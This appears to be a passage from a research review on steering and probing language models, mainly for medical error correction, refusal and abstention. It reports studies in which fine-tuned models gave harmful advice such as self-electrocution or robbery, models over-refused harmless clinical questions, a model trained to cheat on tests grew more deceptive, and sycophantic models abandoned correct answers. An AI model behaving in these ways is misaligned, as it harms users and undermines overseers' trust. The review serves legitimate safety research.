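Liu's main explanation is that the slip direction overlaps with directions the model needs for answering at all. To measure the overlap, he defines a specificity ratio. Let v be the direction for one kind of error and v̄ the average over all three kinds. The ratio is the share of v's squared length that is perpendicular to v̄:

specificity = ‖v − proj(v onto v̄)‖² / ‖v‖² = 1 − cos²(v, v̄)

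A ratio of 0 means v lies entirely along the shared direction, and 1 means v has no component along it. The average for the three kinds of medical error was 0.119. For a refusal direction, which Liu fitted on 20 harmless and 20 harmful requests, the ratio was 0.999. He could steer refusal but could not correct the medical errors, so he suggests checking the ratio before trying to steer.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the medical directions are part of the average they are compared with, while the refusal direction is not. When Liu included refusal in the average, the refusal ratio fell to 0.851 and the ratio for slips rose to 0.335. A random direction would also score about 0.999, because it is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. Random directions don't usually produce useful behaviour, so a high ratio alone can't show that a direction will steer well.

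The cosine between the refusal direction and the slip direction was −0.008, no larger in magnitude than chance would produce. So in this model, a direction built for refusing harmful requests carries almost no information about medical slips, and steering along it should barely change the slip reading.

Liu points out that his results also fit another explanation, in which the model needs the slip direction to reason correctly, so any disturbance to it hurts performance. A third possibility is that the direction mostly records an error that has already happened. Liu fitted it at the last token of finished answers, and a probe at the end of the question separated slips with a balanced accuracy of only 54.4 per cent. Adding the direction while the model is still reasoning may therefore change the record of the mistake without changing the steps that led to it. The harm from erasing the direction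 shows that it matters for answering, but not that it causes slips.

The form of the task may matter as much as the geometry. Correcting exam answers means choosing B on one question and D on the next, so no fixed vector can point to the right option every time. Refusal is a single behaviour that is largely determined at the start of the model's reply, as Liu notes. Triage is closer to refusal because every missed hazard needs the same kind of correction, a more urgent recommendation. This could explain why steering corrected some of the missed hazards in Basu and colleagues' study but did not reliably improve exam answers. It would also explain why false alarms are the natural side effect of steering in triage.

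Liu checked that his code worked by steering the model to refuse. On 50 borderline requests, this raised the number of refusals from 4 to at most 9. But this check used layers 26 to 28 and strengths up to 6, while the medical tests on the same model used layers 11 to 19 and strengths up to 3. The medical settings were strong enough to change answers, but they may have been the wrong settings for improving them.

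A more flexible edit did slightly better. Liu trained a small neural network f to move the hidden states of slips towards the average for correct answers, replacing h with h + f(h). Unlike a fixed vector, f can make a different change for each hidden state. The edit corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy from 66.8 to 69.7 per cent (p = 0.025).

This is only weak evidence that non-linear edits work. The unsteered model's accuracy varied between 64.0 and 67.4 per cent from run to run, and one result this significant is not surprising among several dozen tests. The network also halved the distance between the two groups' averages, so most of that change had no visible benefit.

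### Predicting whether a direction will steer

A team would like to know in advance whether a direction can correct errors or only detect them. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for signs that steering would be unreliable, using 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between matched training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of examples separated clearly along the steering direction.

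The slips Liu studied do badly on the second criterion, because the spread within each group was two to four times the distance between the group averages. Even when he moved the hidden states of slips by the exact difference between the averages, only 58 per cent ended up closer to the correct group.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test based on the model's output. A model ends by multiplying its final hidden state by a matrix W that gives every token a score. The logit lens applies the same step to hidden states from earlier layers. Billa measures how often the correct answer gets the top score there. The reason this should predict steering is that the output step is roughly linear, so

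W(h + d) ≈ Wh + Wd

Adding a direction d raises the logits of tokens with high values in Wd. If those tokens are unrelated to the concept, steering along d won't produce the concept, even if a probe can read it perfectly.

Across 24 simple two-way concepts, the measure's highest value at any layer correlated strongly with the largest steering effect (rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model). Identifying continents, for example, scored about 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in Llama-8B. Concepts about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

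Billa distinguishes three cases. If even a small neural network can't recover the answer from a layer, no steering method can work at that layer. If the network can recover it but the logit lens can't, steering with a difference of means will fail, though a non-linear method might succeed. If the logit lens can recover it too, ordinary steering should work. On questions about capitals and countries in Gemma-2-2B, the network recovered every answer, while the logit lens recovered only 28 per cent.

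Liu adapted this test to medical slips and placed them in the middle group or worse. A logit-lens measure of the slip direction separated the groups with 58.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.5 per cent for a trained probe. The tokens the slip direction favoured, such as "Knight", were unrelated to correctness or medicine.

However, Billa tested only prompts that a single token can complete, while a medical answer may take hundreds. The prediction also depended on comparing similar tasks. Across tasks with different formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant, so a hospital can't assume that the test will rank triage, dosing and diagnosis correctly.

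Billa's results suggest that Liu may have steered too early in the network. In Gemma-2-2B, steering facts at the middle layer had no effect, and only late layers worked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measure peaked between layers 25 and 31, well beyond the layers Liu used for medicine. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) likewise warns that testing every concept at the same layer can make steering look unreliable when a strong intervention exists at another layer. Steering at late layers might still not help with an exam, because a fixed direction there would mostly favour the same tokens whatever the question.

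The gap between reading and control also appears outside medicine. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a direction in a Gemma model showed whether a prior gain or loss had been realised, but adding it didn't reliably change the model's choices about risk. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions about matters such as format and tense. Steering with an average of several probes gave better control than steering with the direction that best separated the groups.

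Some of the variation in steering success may come from individual prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses hidden states to predict whether a steering attempt will succeed before the model has finished its reply. This could save effort on cases where steering would fail, but it doesn't make those cases correctable.

### Resisting a mistaken user

Steering has worked well on one medical problem. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, studied models that give up a correct answer when a user insists on a false one. In their example, a patient's record gives a blood value of 4.2 mmol/L, but the user says it is 6.2. The unsteered model agrees with the user and recommends calcium gluconate, which the patient doesn't need.

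Tripathi and colleagues built their directions from clinical examples too. Each pair had the same record and question, but one reply kept to the record and the other gave in. From 140 training pairs for each behaviour, they found the attention heads that best separated the two replies and kept only those whose removal weakened the behaviour they wanted. They then changed the output h of each chosen head to

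h′ = h + α·s·ρ·σ·v

Here v is the direction from giving in towards keeping to the record, α is a fixed strength, and σ is how much the head normally varies. The factor ρ weakens the steering after the first few tokens. The gate s is a detector's score between 0 and 1 for whether the latest message contains a false claim or pressures the model, so an ordinary question gets almost no steering.

The test used 600 conversations per model, each with up to four increasingly insistent messages. Without steering, the small medical model MedGemma 1.5 4B gave in during 570 of them. With steering, it held out longer in 551 conversations and gave in earlier in 12. Gemma 3 12B held out longer in 487 and gave in earlier in 48. Steering hardly changed answers to ordinary questions.

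Correcting this error requires the same behaviour every time, as refusal does. Steering also doesn't have to supply knowledge or fix a chain of reasoning, because the correct value is in the record and the model has usually just stated it. The result is therefore compatible with Liu's failures on exam questions.

The team used a deliberately plain system prompt and didn't test whether an instruction to trust the record would have worked as well. Steering could also make a model reject a user's correct information. To test this, the team planted a wrong answer in 100 further cases and then asked the model to check the record again. MedGemma rejected information that the record supported in two cases, and Gemma in none. But the user never stated the correct value, so this doesn't show how the models would respond to a nurse who correctly contradicts them.

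### Using the reading without steering

A probe that can't correct an answer may still help decide whether to give it, a use called selective abstention. Liu trained a probe to separate right from wrong exam answers after the model had finished writing, and let the system withhold the answers with the lowest scores.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out answers to the training questions but only 0.610 on the test questions. It lost about half of its advantage over guessing, even though both sets of questions came from the same medical exam. Liu attributes most of the drop to sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. The training answers used a temperature of 0.8 and the test answers 0.1, and directions fitted at the two settings had a cosine similarity of only about 0.41.

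The probe still did better than the best measure of uncertainty taken from a single answer, which scored 0.569. When the system answered only the 60 per cent of questions with the highest probe scores, accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points to 72.3 per cent. At that setting, the hospital's assistant would pass about 509 of the 1,273 questions to a doctor and still get about 212 of the other 764 wrong.

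Asking the model to state its confidence worked slightly better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Agreement among ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.804 but took ten times the compute, so a hospital with enough compute may not need a probe.

A probe can also decide when to start a different kind of correction. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, built such a system at Ant Group for a medical model with 100 billion parameters. Small probes watch for signs that an answer is heading towards a medical error, such as a wrong dose or a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. When they raise an alarm, the system brings in a copy of the model that the team had trained on harmful medical answers, and favours tokens that this copy finds less likely:

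new score = (1 + α) × original model's score − α × harmful copy's score

Suppose the original model gives "50 mg" a score of 2.0 and "5 mg" a score of 1.8, while the harmful copy gives them 3.0 and 1.0. With α = 2, the new scores are 0 and 3.4, so "5 mg" now ranks higher. The system selects only from tokens that the original model already ranks highly, which limits how much the edit can change the output.

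On the test set, this steering turned 12.6 per cent of erroneous answers into safe ones and another 12.5 per cent into answers the graders found uncertain. It also made 1.8 per cent of the safe answers wrong or uncertain. Whether it helps overall depends on how common errors are. If 100 of 1,000 answers contained an error, steering at these rates would fully correct about 13 of them and make about 17 safe answers wrong or uncertain.

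The probes helped mainly by limiting when the correction was applied. Applying it to every token lowered scores on five of six general and medical benchmarks, including a fall from 66.7 to 60.0 per cent on competition mathematics. When the probes controlled the correction, it never started on five of the benchmarks and started on under 5 per cent of questions in the sixth. But the probes caught only 52 per cent of harmful answers at a setting that allowed false alarms on up to 10 per cent of safe ones. They were all trained to detect medical risk, so the system doesn't show that a general error probe could do the same job.

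None of these methods supplies a fact that the model has never learned. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025), extra reasoning and voting among several answers corrected the answers to some questions that small models sometimes got right, but to almost none that they always got wrong. On medical exam questions, retrieved text that stated the missing fact helped most. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) combines retrieval with a probe that checks each step of the model's reasoning for factual errors. When the probe flags a step, the system looks up medical text and has the model rewrite that step.

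## Whether harmfulness and refusal directions cover specialised requests

Liu couldn't steer a model towards better answers on a medical exam, but he could make it refuse more often. This suggests that if the hospital's assistant can't give the right dose, steering could perhaps make it decline to answer. Liu's refusal direction wouldn't show when to do this, since its cosine similarity with the direction for medical errors was close to zero.

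Researchers usually build refusal directions from requests that are themselves harmful, such as asking for help breaking into a database. A parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a baby is asking a harmless question, but an answer with the wrong dose or a missing warning could harm the baby. A general direction would help here only if the model's concepts of "harmful" and "refuse" also cover bad answers and missing knowledge.

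### From one direction to two

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) defines the refusal direction as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Steering along this direction made chat models refuse harmless instructions.

However, the harmful instructions are also the ones that the model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated these two properties by adding harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused. Hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, clustered by whether the model would refuse.

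Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

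"No" is also a typical refusal word, so the second result can be read in two ways. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making such words more likely. That could be dangerous in a hospital, because a "No" produced this way would sound like reassurance to a nurse asking whether two drugs interact.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. Steering along a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the Llama result disappeared in a stricter version that matched the steering strength to that of a random direction.

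Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A harmfulness direction fitted on crime may therefore work poorly on medical risks. But they compared different kinds of harmful request, and a bad answer to a harmless question differs even more from the data used to fit these directions.

### Eleven reasons to refuse

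In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each of eleven groups of prompts. Some groups concerned crime, hate speech or professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. Others contained requests that were incomplete, impossible for a model to carry out, or harmless but alarmingly worded.

In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6. Directions fitted on different samples from one category typically had cosines of 0.95 or more, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories.

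The remaining similarity is harder to interpret, because ten of the eleven directions are calculated by subtracting the average for the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the averages for two refusal categories and the benign pool are equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. Unrelated categories could therefore produce cosines in the observed range.

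The steering results are better evidence that the directions have something in common. The team used 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model got half of each group right. Steering left accuracy between 47.5 and 53.5 per cent for every direction in all three models, because unjustified refusals rose along with justified ones. A direction that added only justified refusals would have raised accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent. Steering with the professional advice direction made Gemma and Llama refuse all 200 prompts.

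When a model refuses nearly everything, different directions have nearly equal accuracy. However, Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found broadly the same trade-off.

The directions differed more in the reasons the models gave. The team steered the models on harmful prompts they already refused and had a language model classify the replies. The table shows the most common type of reply for four of the directions.

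| Direction fitted on | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | Safety (100%) | Safety (80%) | Safety (100%) |
| Unqualified professional advice | Safety (100%) | Safety (88%) | Safety (100%) |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |

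The professional advice direction is the closest of the eleven to medicine and law, but it mostly produced refusals based on safety or ethics. In one example, a model steered along it refused to help steal from an old lady and added that it was not a lawyer. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a core set of features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus more specialised ones, including some for legal disclaimers. This would explain why different directions have similar effects on whether a model refuses but change the reasons it gives.

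### Declining for lack of knowledge

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched requests. One request in each set is unanswerable because it concerns something invented or unsupported, such as the phone number of a fictional person. Another is inappropriate because it concerns a real and sensitive target. Each of these two requests has a similarly worded control that the model should answer.

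The team studied three models, plus a copy of each that they had trained to refuse for both reasons. They fitted one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals, each relative to its controls. At the layer where the two were most similar, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79. The team also reports that each direction, scaled to length one, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along their common direction. That isn't separate evidence, because it follows from the cosine c:

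√((1 + c)/2), which is 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79

Probes fitted on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, about as well as they classified safety refusals. Probes fitted on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63 per cent on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Part of this difference may come from a badly placed threshold, which lowers accuracy even when the probe ranks examples well.

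A safety-derived probe can detect some refusals caused by missing knowledge. But Son and colleagues kept only sets in which every model refused both requests and answered both controls, so the probe detected refusals that the models were already going to make. The hospital's problem is with questions that its assistant can't answer but answers anyway.

The topics also made transfer more likely. They included access to personal data, fraud and cybersecurity, so a request for an invented person's phone number may partly register as a privacy problem, while an unanswerable question about a rare drug interaction probably wouldn't.

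Other studies found less similarity between safety refusal and abstention, where a model declines because it has no reliable answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined directions for missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and false premises. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) changed one element of a question at a time, such as replacing *Pride and Prejudice* with a nonexistent novel.

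| Study | Reason for abstaining | Training prompts | Cosine with safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Invented or unsupported target | Matched pairs, same topics as safety requests | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Missing evidence, unsolvable problem or false premise | Different datasets from the safety requests | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Fictional subject | Matched pairs, different topics from the safety requests | 0.19 |
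| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguous question | Matched pairs, different topics from the safety requests | 0.09 |

The highest cosines come from the study that used the same topics for both kinds of request, so shared subject matter may explain part of the similarity. The studies also used different models, and Itai and colleagues compared directions from layers up to three apart, which could have lowered their cosines.

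Even a cosine of 0.19 can matter for steering. Itai and colleagues mainly used steps of length 16, and a step that long along the harm direction also shifts the activation by about 16 × 0.19 = 3 along the knowledge direction. In their experiments, steering along either the harm or the knowledge direction changed all three kinds of abstention. Steering along the ambiguity direction affected abstention over missing knowledge but not refusals of harmful requests. Their two models were small, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and they built the test questions the same way as the training questions.

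Lim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what a hospital could expect from steering. They took answerable questions on which three models did not abstain, then added either the abstention direction or the safety-refusal direction at the same layer and strength. With the abstention direction, 87 to 96 per cent of valid replies cited problems such as missing information or a false premise, while 96 to 100 per cent gave safety reasons with the safety-refusal direction. A safety-derived direction would probably make a medical assistant decline, but the assistant would tell the patient that the question was unsafe when the real problem was missing knowledge.

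*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) makes a similar distinction for questions about images. It uses the term "policy spillover" for cases where a model declines a harmless question about a picture on safety grounds. Such a refusal doesn't show that the model detected that the picture lacks the answer.

The abstention direction raised abstention to between 88 and 93 per cent on TriviaQA, a dataset that Lim and colleagues hadn't used to build it. These questions were answerable, so the result shows that the direction can make models abstain, but not that it identifies questions they can't answer. The direction also made models abstain in open-ended conversation.

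Some of the replies were false as well. The steered Qwen model answered that nobody had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, although Cleopatra did. A medical assistant steered this way might answer that a drug has no established dose instead of answering "I don't know."

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) selects directions by how strongly they push a model to reply "unanswerable". This also favours directions that make the model abstain, so a hospital would still need to test separately whether the abstentions are justified.

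Giving models an explicit option to abstain is a simpler change that may help more. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that even accurate models often fail to abstain on medical multiple-choice questions when they are uncertain. Adding this option consistently helped, while larger models and advanced prompting brought little improvement.

### Refusing harmless tasks

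Doctors and lawyers often need to discuss things that sound dangerous. A model over-refuses when it rejects safe questions that contain alarming words. *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark for medical models, includes questions of this kind, such as requests to define the lethal dose of morphine or explain how to manage suicidal thoughts.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B across tasks including translation, sentiment analysis and answering questions from documents. In one example, the user asks only for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" The hidden states for such mistaken refusals clustered with those for other prompts of the same task rather than with those for refusals of harmful requests. The over-refusal directions also varied between tasks, and their average had a cosine of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal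 direction at layer 17.

Maskey and colleagues conclude that refusals of harmful requests share one direction across tasks, while over-refusals don't. Their evidence for the first claim is weaker, because most of their harmful requests were direct instructions or rephrasing tasks, which gave little variety for testing it. They also computed the harmful-refusal and over-refusal directions by subtracting the same average for answered benign prompts, so the cosine similarity of 0.41 between the directions may overstate what they share.

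The study included no medical or legal tasks. If the pattern holds in medicine, an assistant's mistaken refusals might look different inside the model when it translates a leaflet than when it summarises a patient's notes. A hospital would then need examples from both tasks to detect these refusals reliably.

### What triggers a refusal

Even without a general harm direction, a model could refuse to help with professional misconduct if refusal drew on its wider moral knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of matched requests. The method copies part of one request's hidden state into the other's, as Campos and colleagues did with verdicts on code, and measures how much refusal and moral judgement change. The table gives each change as a share of the change from copying the whole state.

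| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content kept changing the model's judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three directions. Copying a single harm direction had a similar effect on refusal (0.33). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a sense of harm rather than on broader moral content. The evidence is tentative because the study's interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17 per cent of the most severe requests in a test of harmful intent.

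Results differed in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral content affected refusal about as much as it affected judgement (0.85 and 0.79), while harm alone accounted for 0.59. Qwen2.5-7B seemed to use more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to say how much more. In GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal direction was closer to harm than to other moral content, but this result came only from comparing directions, without any copying.

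A refusal that depends on broad moral content might cover a request to hide a side effect from a patient, even if the request doesn't mention violence or crime. It wouldn't cover an honest dosing mistake, because nothing about the request is immoral.

### When the harm is in the answer

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested a general refusal direction in a clinical setting. They fitted it on ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and applied it to social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The direction predicted which posts the models would refuse to engage with.

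The direction therefore transferred, but the refusals it predicted were failures, because a person in crisis needs a reply. Phi-4-mini refused 21 to 28 per cent of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5 to 19 per cent. A hospital could use the reading as a warning that its assistant is about to refuse someone.

A refusal direction would miss most of the problems other than refusal. Most of the eight models rarely refused, yet a language-model judge found at least one fault in 18 to 64 per cent of replies to Reddit posts, depending on the model. The main fault was not attending to what the person had disclosed. The models engaged more when told that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, but their replies weren't reliably safer. A response protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and faulty replies.

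Other medical dangers may produce no refusal. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes tests in which models answered medical questions using altered evidence. A judge found no refusals among 1,600 sampled replies, even to potentially hazardous questions. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) introduces a benchmark of requests in which a plausible clinical, educational or emergency setting hides the danger. It scores more than refusal, because a model can refuse part of a request and still give unsafe details.

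A probe at the end of a request is also applied before the model answers, so it can't separate right doses from wrong ones when the model sometimes gives each for the same request.

A useful harmfulness probe therefore has to be run on the reply and trained on labels that describe the reply. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) defines harm by what the assistant's reply does to the person affected. In one group of examples, the assistant has an institutional role, such as sorting telemedicine cases by urgency, and can either protect patients or put efficiency or revenue ahead of their welfare. These examples are closer to professional harm, but the bad replies still contain a visible choice against the patient, which a mistaken dose doesn't.

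The same limitation affects selective steering. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several systems that monitor hidden states and steer towards refusal only when the input seems harmful. This should reduce needless refusals, but there is no reason to expect a detector of harmful requests to respond to an ordinary question about a baby's medicine.

No published study seems to have tested a general harmfulness or refusal direction on legitimate legal or financial questions where the answer could be harmful. Joad and colleagues fitted a professional advice direction, but they used requests that a model should decline, not good and bad answers to legitimate questions.

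For some questions, a developer can avoid the problem by deciding in advance that the model shouldn't answer. *Aletheia* (2026), a clinical system for places with few resources, uses a 3-billion-parameter model that would normally answer a question about a newborn's antibiotic dose. Ordinary software checks the clinician's text and blocks dosing and prescription requests before they reach the model. It blocks text only when it detects both a request and a hazard, so a note that a patient has already received a drug can pass. The check made no errors on 21 test questions, but that is too few to show how it would handle unusual wording.

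## Whether bad advice in different fields shares one misalignment direction

There is little reason to expect a refusal direction to respond when a model gives a wrong dose. Fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small set of examples, have found a closer link between wrong answers and a broad concept. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

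Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues apply the term only when the question and the harmful content are both outside the training field and a loss of ability doesn't explain the change. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice qualifies if it starts recommending fraud, but not if it only gives bad medical advice.

If wrong answers in medicine, law and code all push a model in the same direction, that direction links the errors in each field to something general.

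### Wrong advice in eight fields

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions on each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. For a question about nosebleeds after a sauna, the obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, while the subtly wrong one recommends taking aspirin beforehand to thin the blood, which could make the bleeding worse.

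The team fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on these datasets and asked the copies 44 general questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wrong advice in every field produced broad misalignment to a similar degree, while correct advice did not. Insecure code had a weaker effect. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, but grading may explain part of that difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave absurd answers more often, and the team discarded those answers and replaced them with new samples.

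The wrong answers came from a model instructed to give them, so their wording might have contained some malice that affected the training. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Rewarding wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, though one model rewarded for wrong health advice never learned the task. Because a reward carries far less information than a written answer, the researchers suspect that the training activates something the model already represents.

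### A feature for a toxic character

To find what the training had activated, the team used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a hidden state h with a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and aᵢ measures how active feature i is. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, of which only 64 could be active at any token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages where it is most active.

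The team measured how much fine-tuning raised each feature's average activity on the test questions. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that rose most and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without limits.

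Adding this feature's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies, including those trained on insecure code. The rise in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones, but the team had ranked the features using nine of the same misaligned copies, so the perfect separation is partly a result of selection.

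Two other experiments are more convincing. In the first, a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but the feature was more active in it than in a comparison copy. The copy trained to cheat had become more deceptive in other tests. In the second, the team mixed correct and wrong training data. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the examples were malicious code or wrong health advice, but misaligned answers didn't appear until the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

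One feature may respond to so many subjects because it makes all the wrong answers easier to predict. When Wang and colleagues added its direction to the original model, the model became better at predicting every set of wrong advice and worse at predicting nearly every set of correct advice. Training on wrong advice can therefore reduce the model's prediction error by strengthening this one feature. This explanation resembles the argument for a general truth direction.

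Bad training also weakens other features. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identifies an "assistant persona" feature whose activity fell the most. Raising its activity again brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all of OpenAI's misaligned models.

Good training in one field can undo much of the misalignment caused by bad training in another. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on correct health advice, the insecure-code copy gave misaligned answers only 0.5 per cent of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such rapid recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment, but differences in response length explained most of this effect.

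### From one kind of advice to another

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method to find a misalignment direction, taking the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers from one fine-tuned model. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction made the original model misaligned, and erasing it made many differently fine-tuned models more aligned.

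The directions from models trained on different datasets were also similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. That is high but leaves room for differences. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, erasing one leaves

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

of the other's length. A direction from one model could therefore remove much of another model's misalignment without removing all of it.

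The usual datasets in this work are bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They cover different subjects, but in each one a user asks for advice and receives a short answer. The similarity between their misalignment directions could therefore depend on this shared format as well as the harmful content.

Li and colleagues tested this by comparing directions from a wider range of datasets. One dataset contained unpopular aesthetic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such tastes can also cause emergent misalignment. They also rewrote some of the datasets as programming tasks. The table gives the average cosine between directions across layers.

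| Model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and medical advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

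In Olmo, the two kinds of bad advice gave similar directions, in line with the earlier work, but insecure code gave a nearly unrelated one. In the medical rows for Qwen, rewriting the same advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46, so format must account for part of what these directions capture.

### Insecure code and medical advice

Li and colleagues then tried to repair an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice by erasing a misalignment direction taken from a version trained on insecure code. Before any erasure, the medical model gave coherent, misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Erasing its own misalignment direction at layer 32 reduced this to 1.30 per cent, but erasing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 per cent, more than three times the original rate.

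This is the clearest failed transfer between two kinds of bad training, and a developer who relied on the code direction would have made the medical model worse. The cosines alone don't explain the increase, because erasing a direction almost perpendicular to the medical one should barely change the reading along the medical one. The code direction may also carry information that the medical model uses to give harmless answers, or the model may be sensitive to any change at that layer. Li and colleagues report no comparison with a random direction, which would help separate these explanations, and they tested this transfer in only one model.

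The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that one feature controls misalignment from both code and advice. The two can be compatible, because a difference of means includes everything that changed between the two groups of answers. Suppose the first coordinate represents a toxic character that both models share, the second represents something specific to medical advice, and the third something specific to code. The two directions might be

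medical: (1, 3, 0)

code: (1, 0, 5)

The two directions have a cosine of 1/(√10 × √26), or about 0.06, although both contain the same amount of the shared feature. A sparse autoencoder might isolate that feature, whereas erasing either full direction would mainly remove something specific to its dataset. This is only a possible explanation, since the studies used different models and nobody seems to have looked for OpenAI's toxic persona feature in Olmo.

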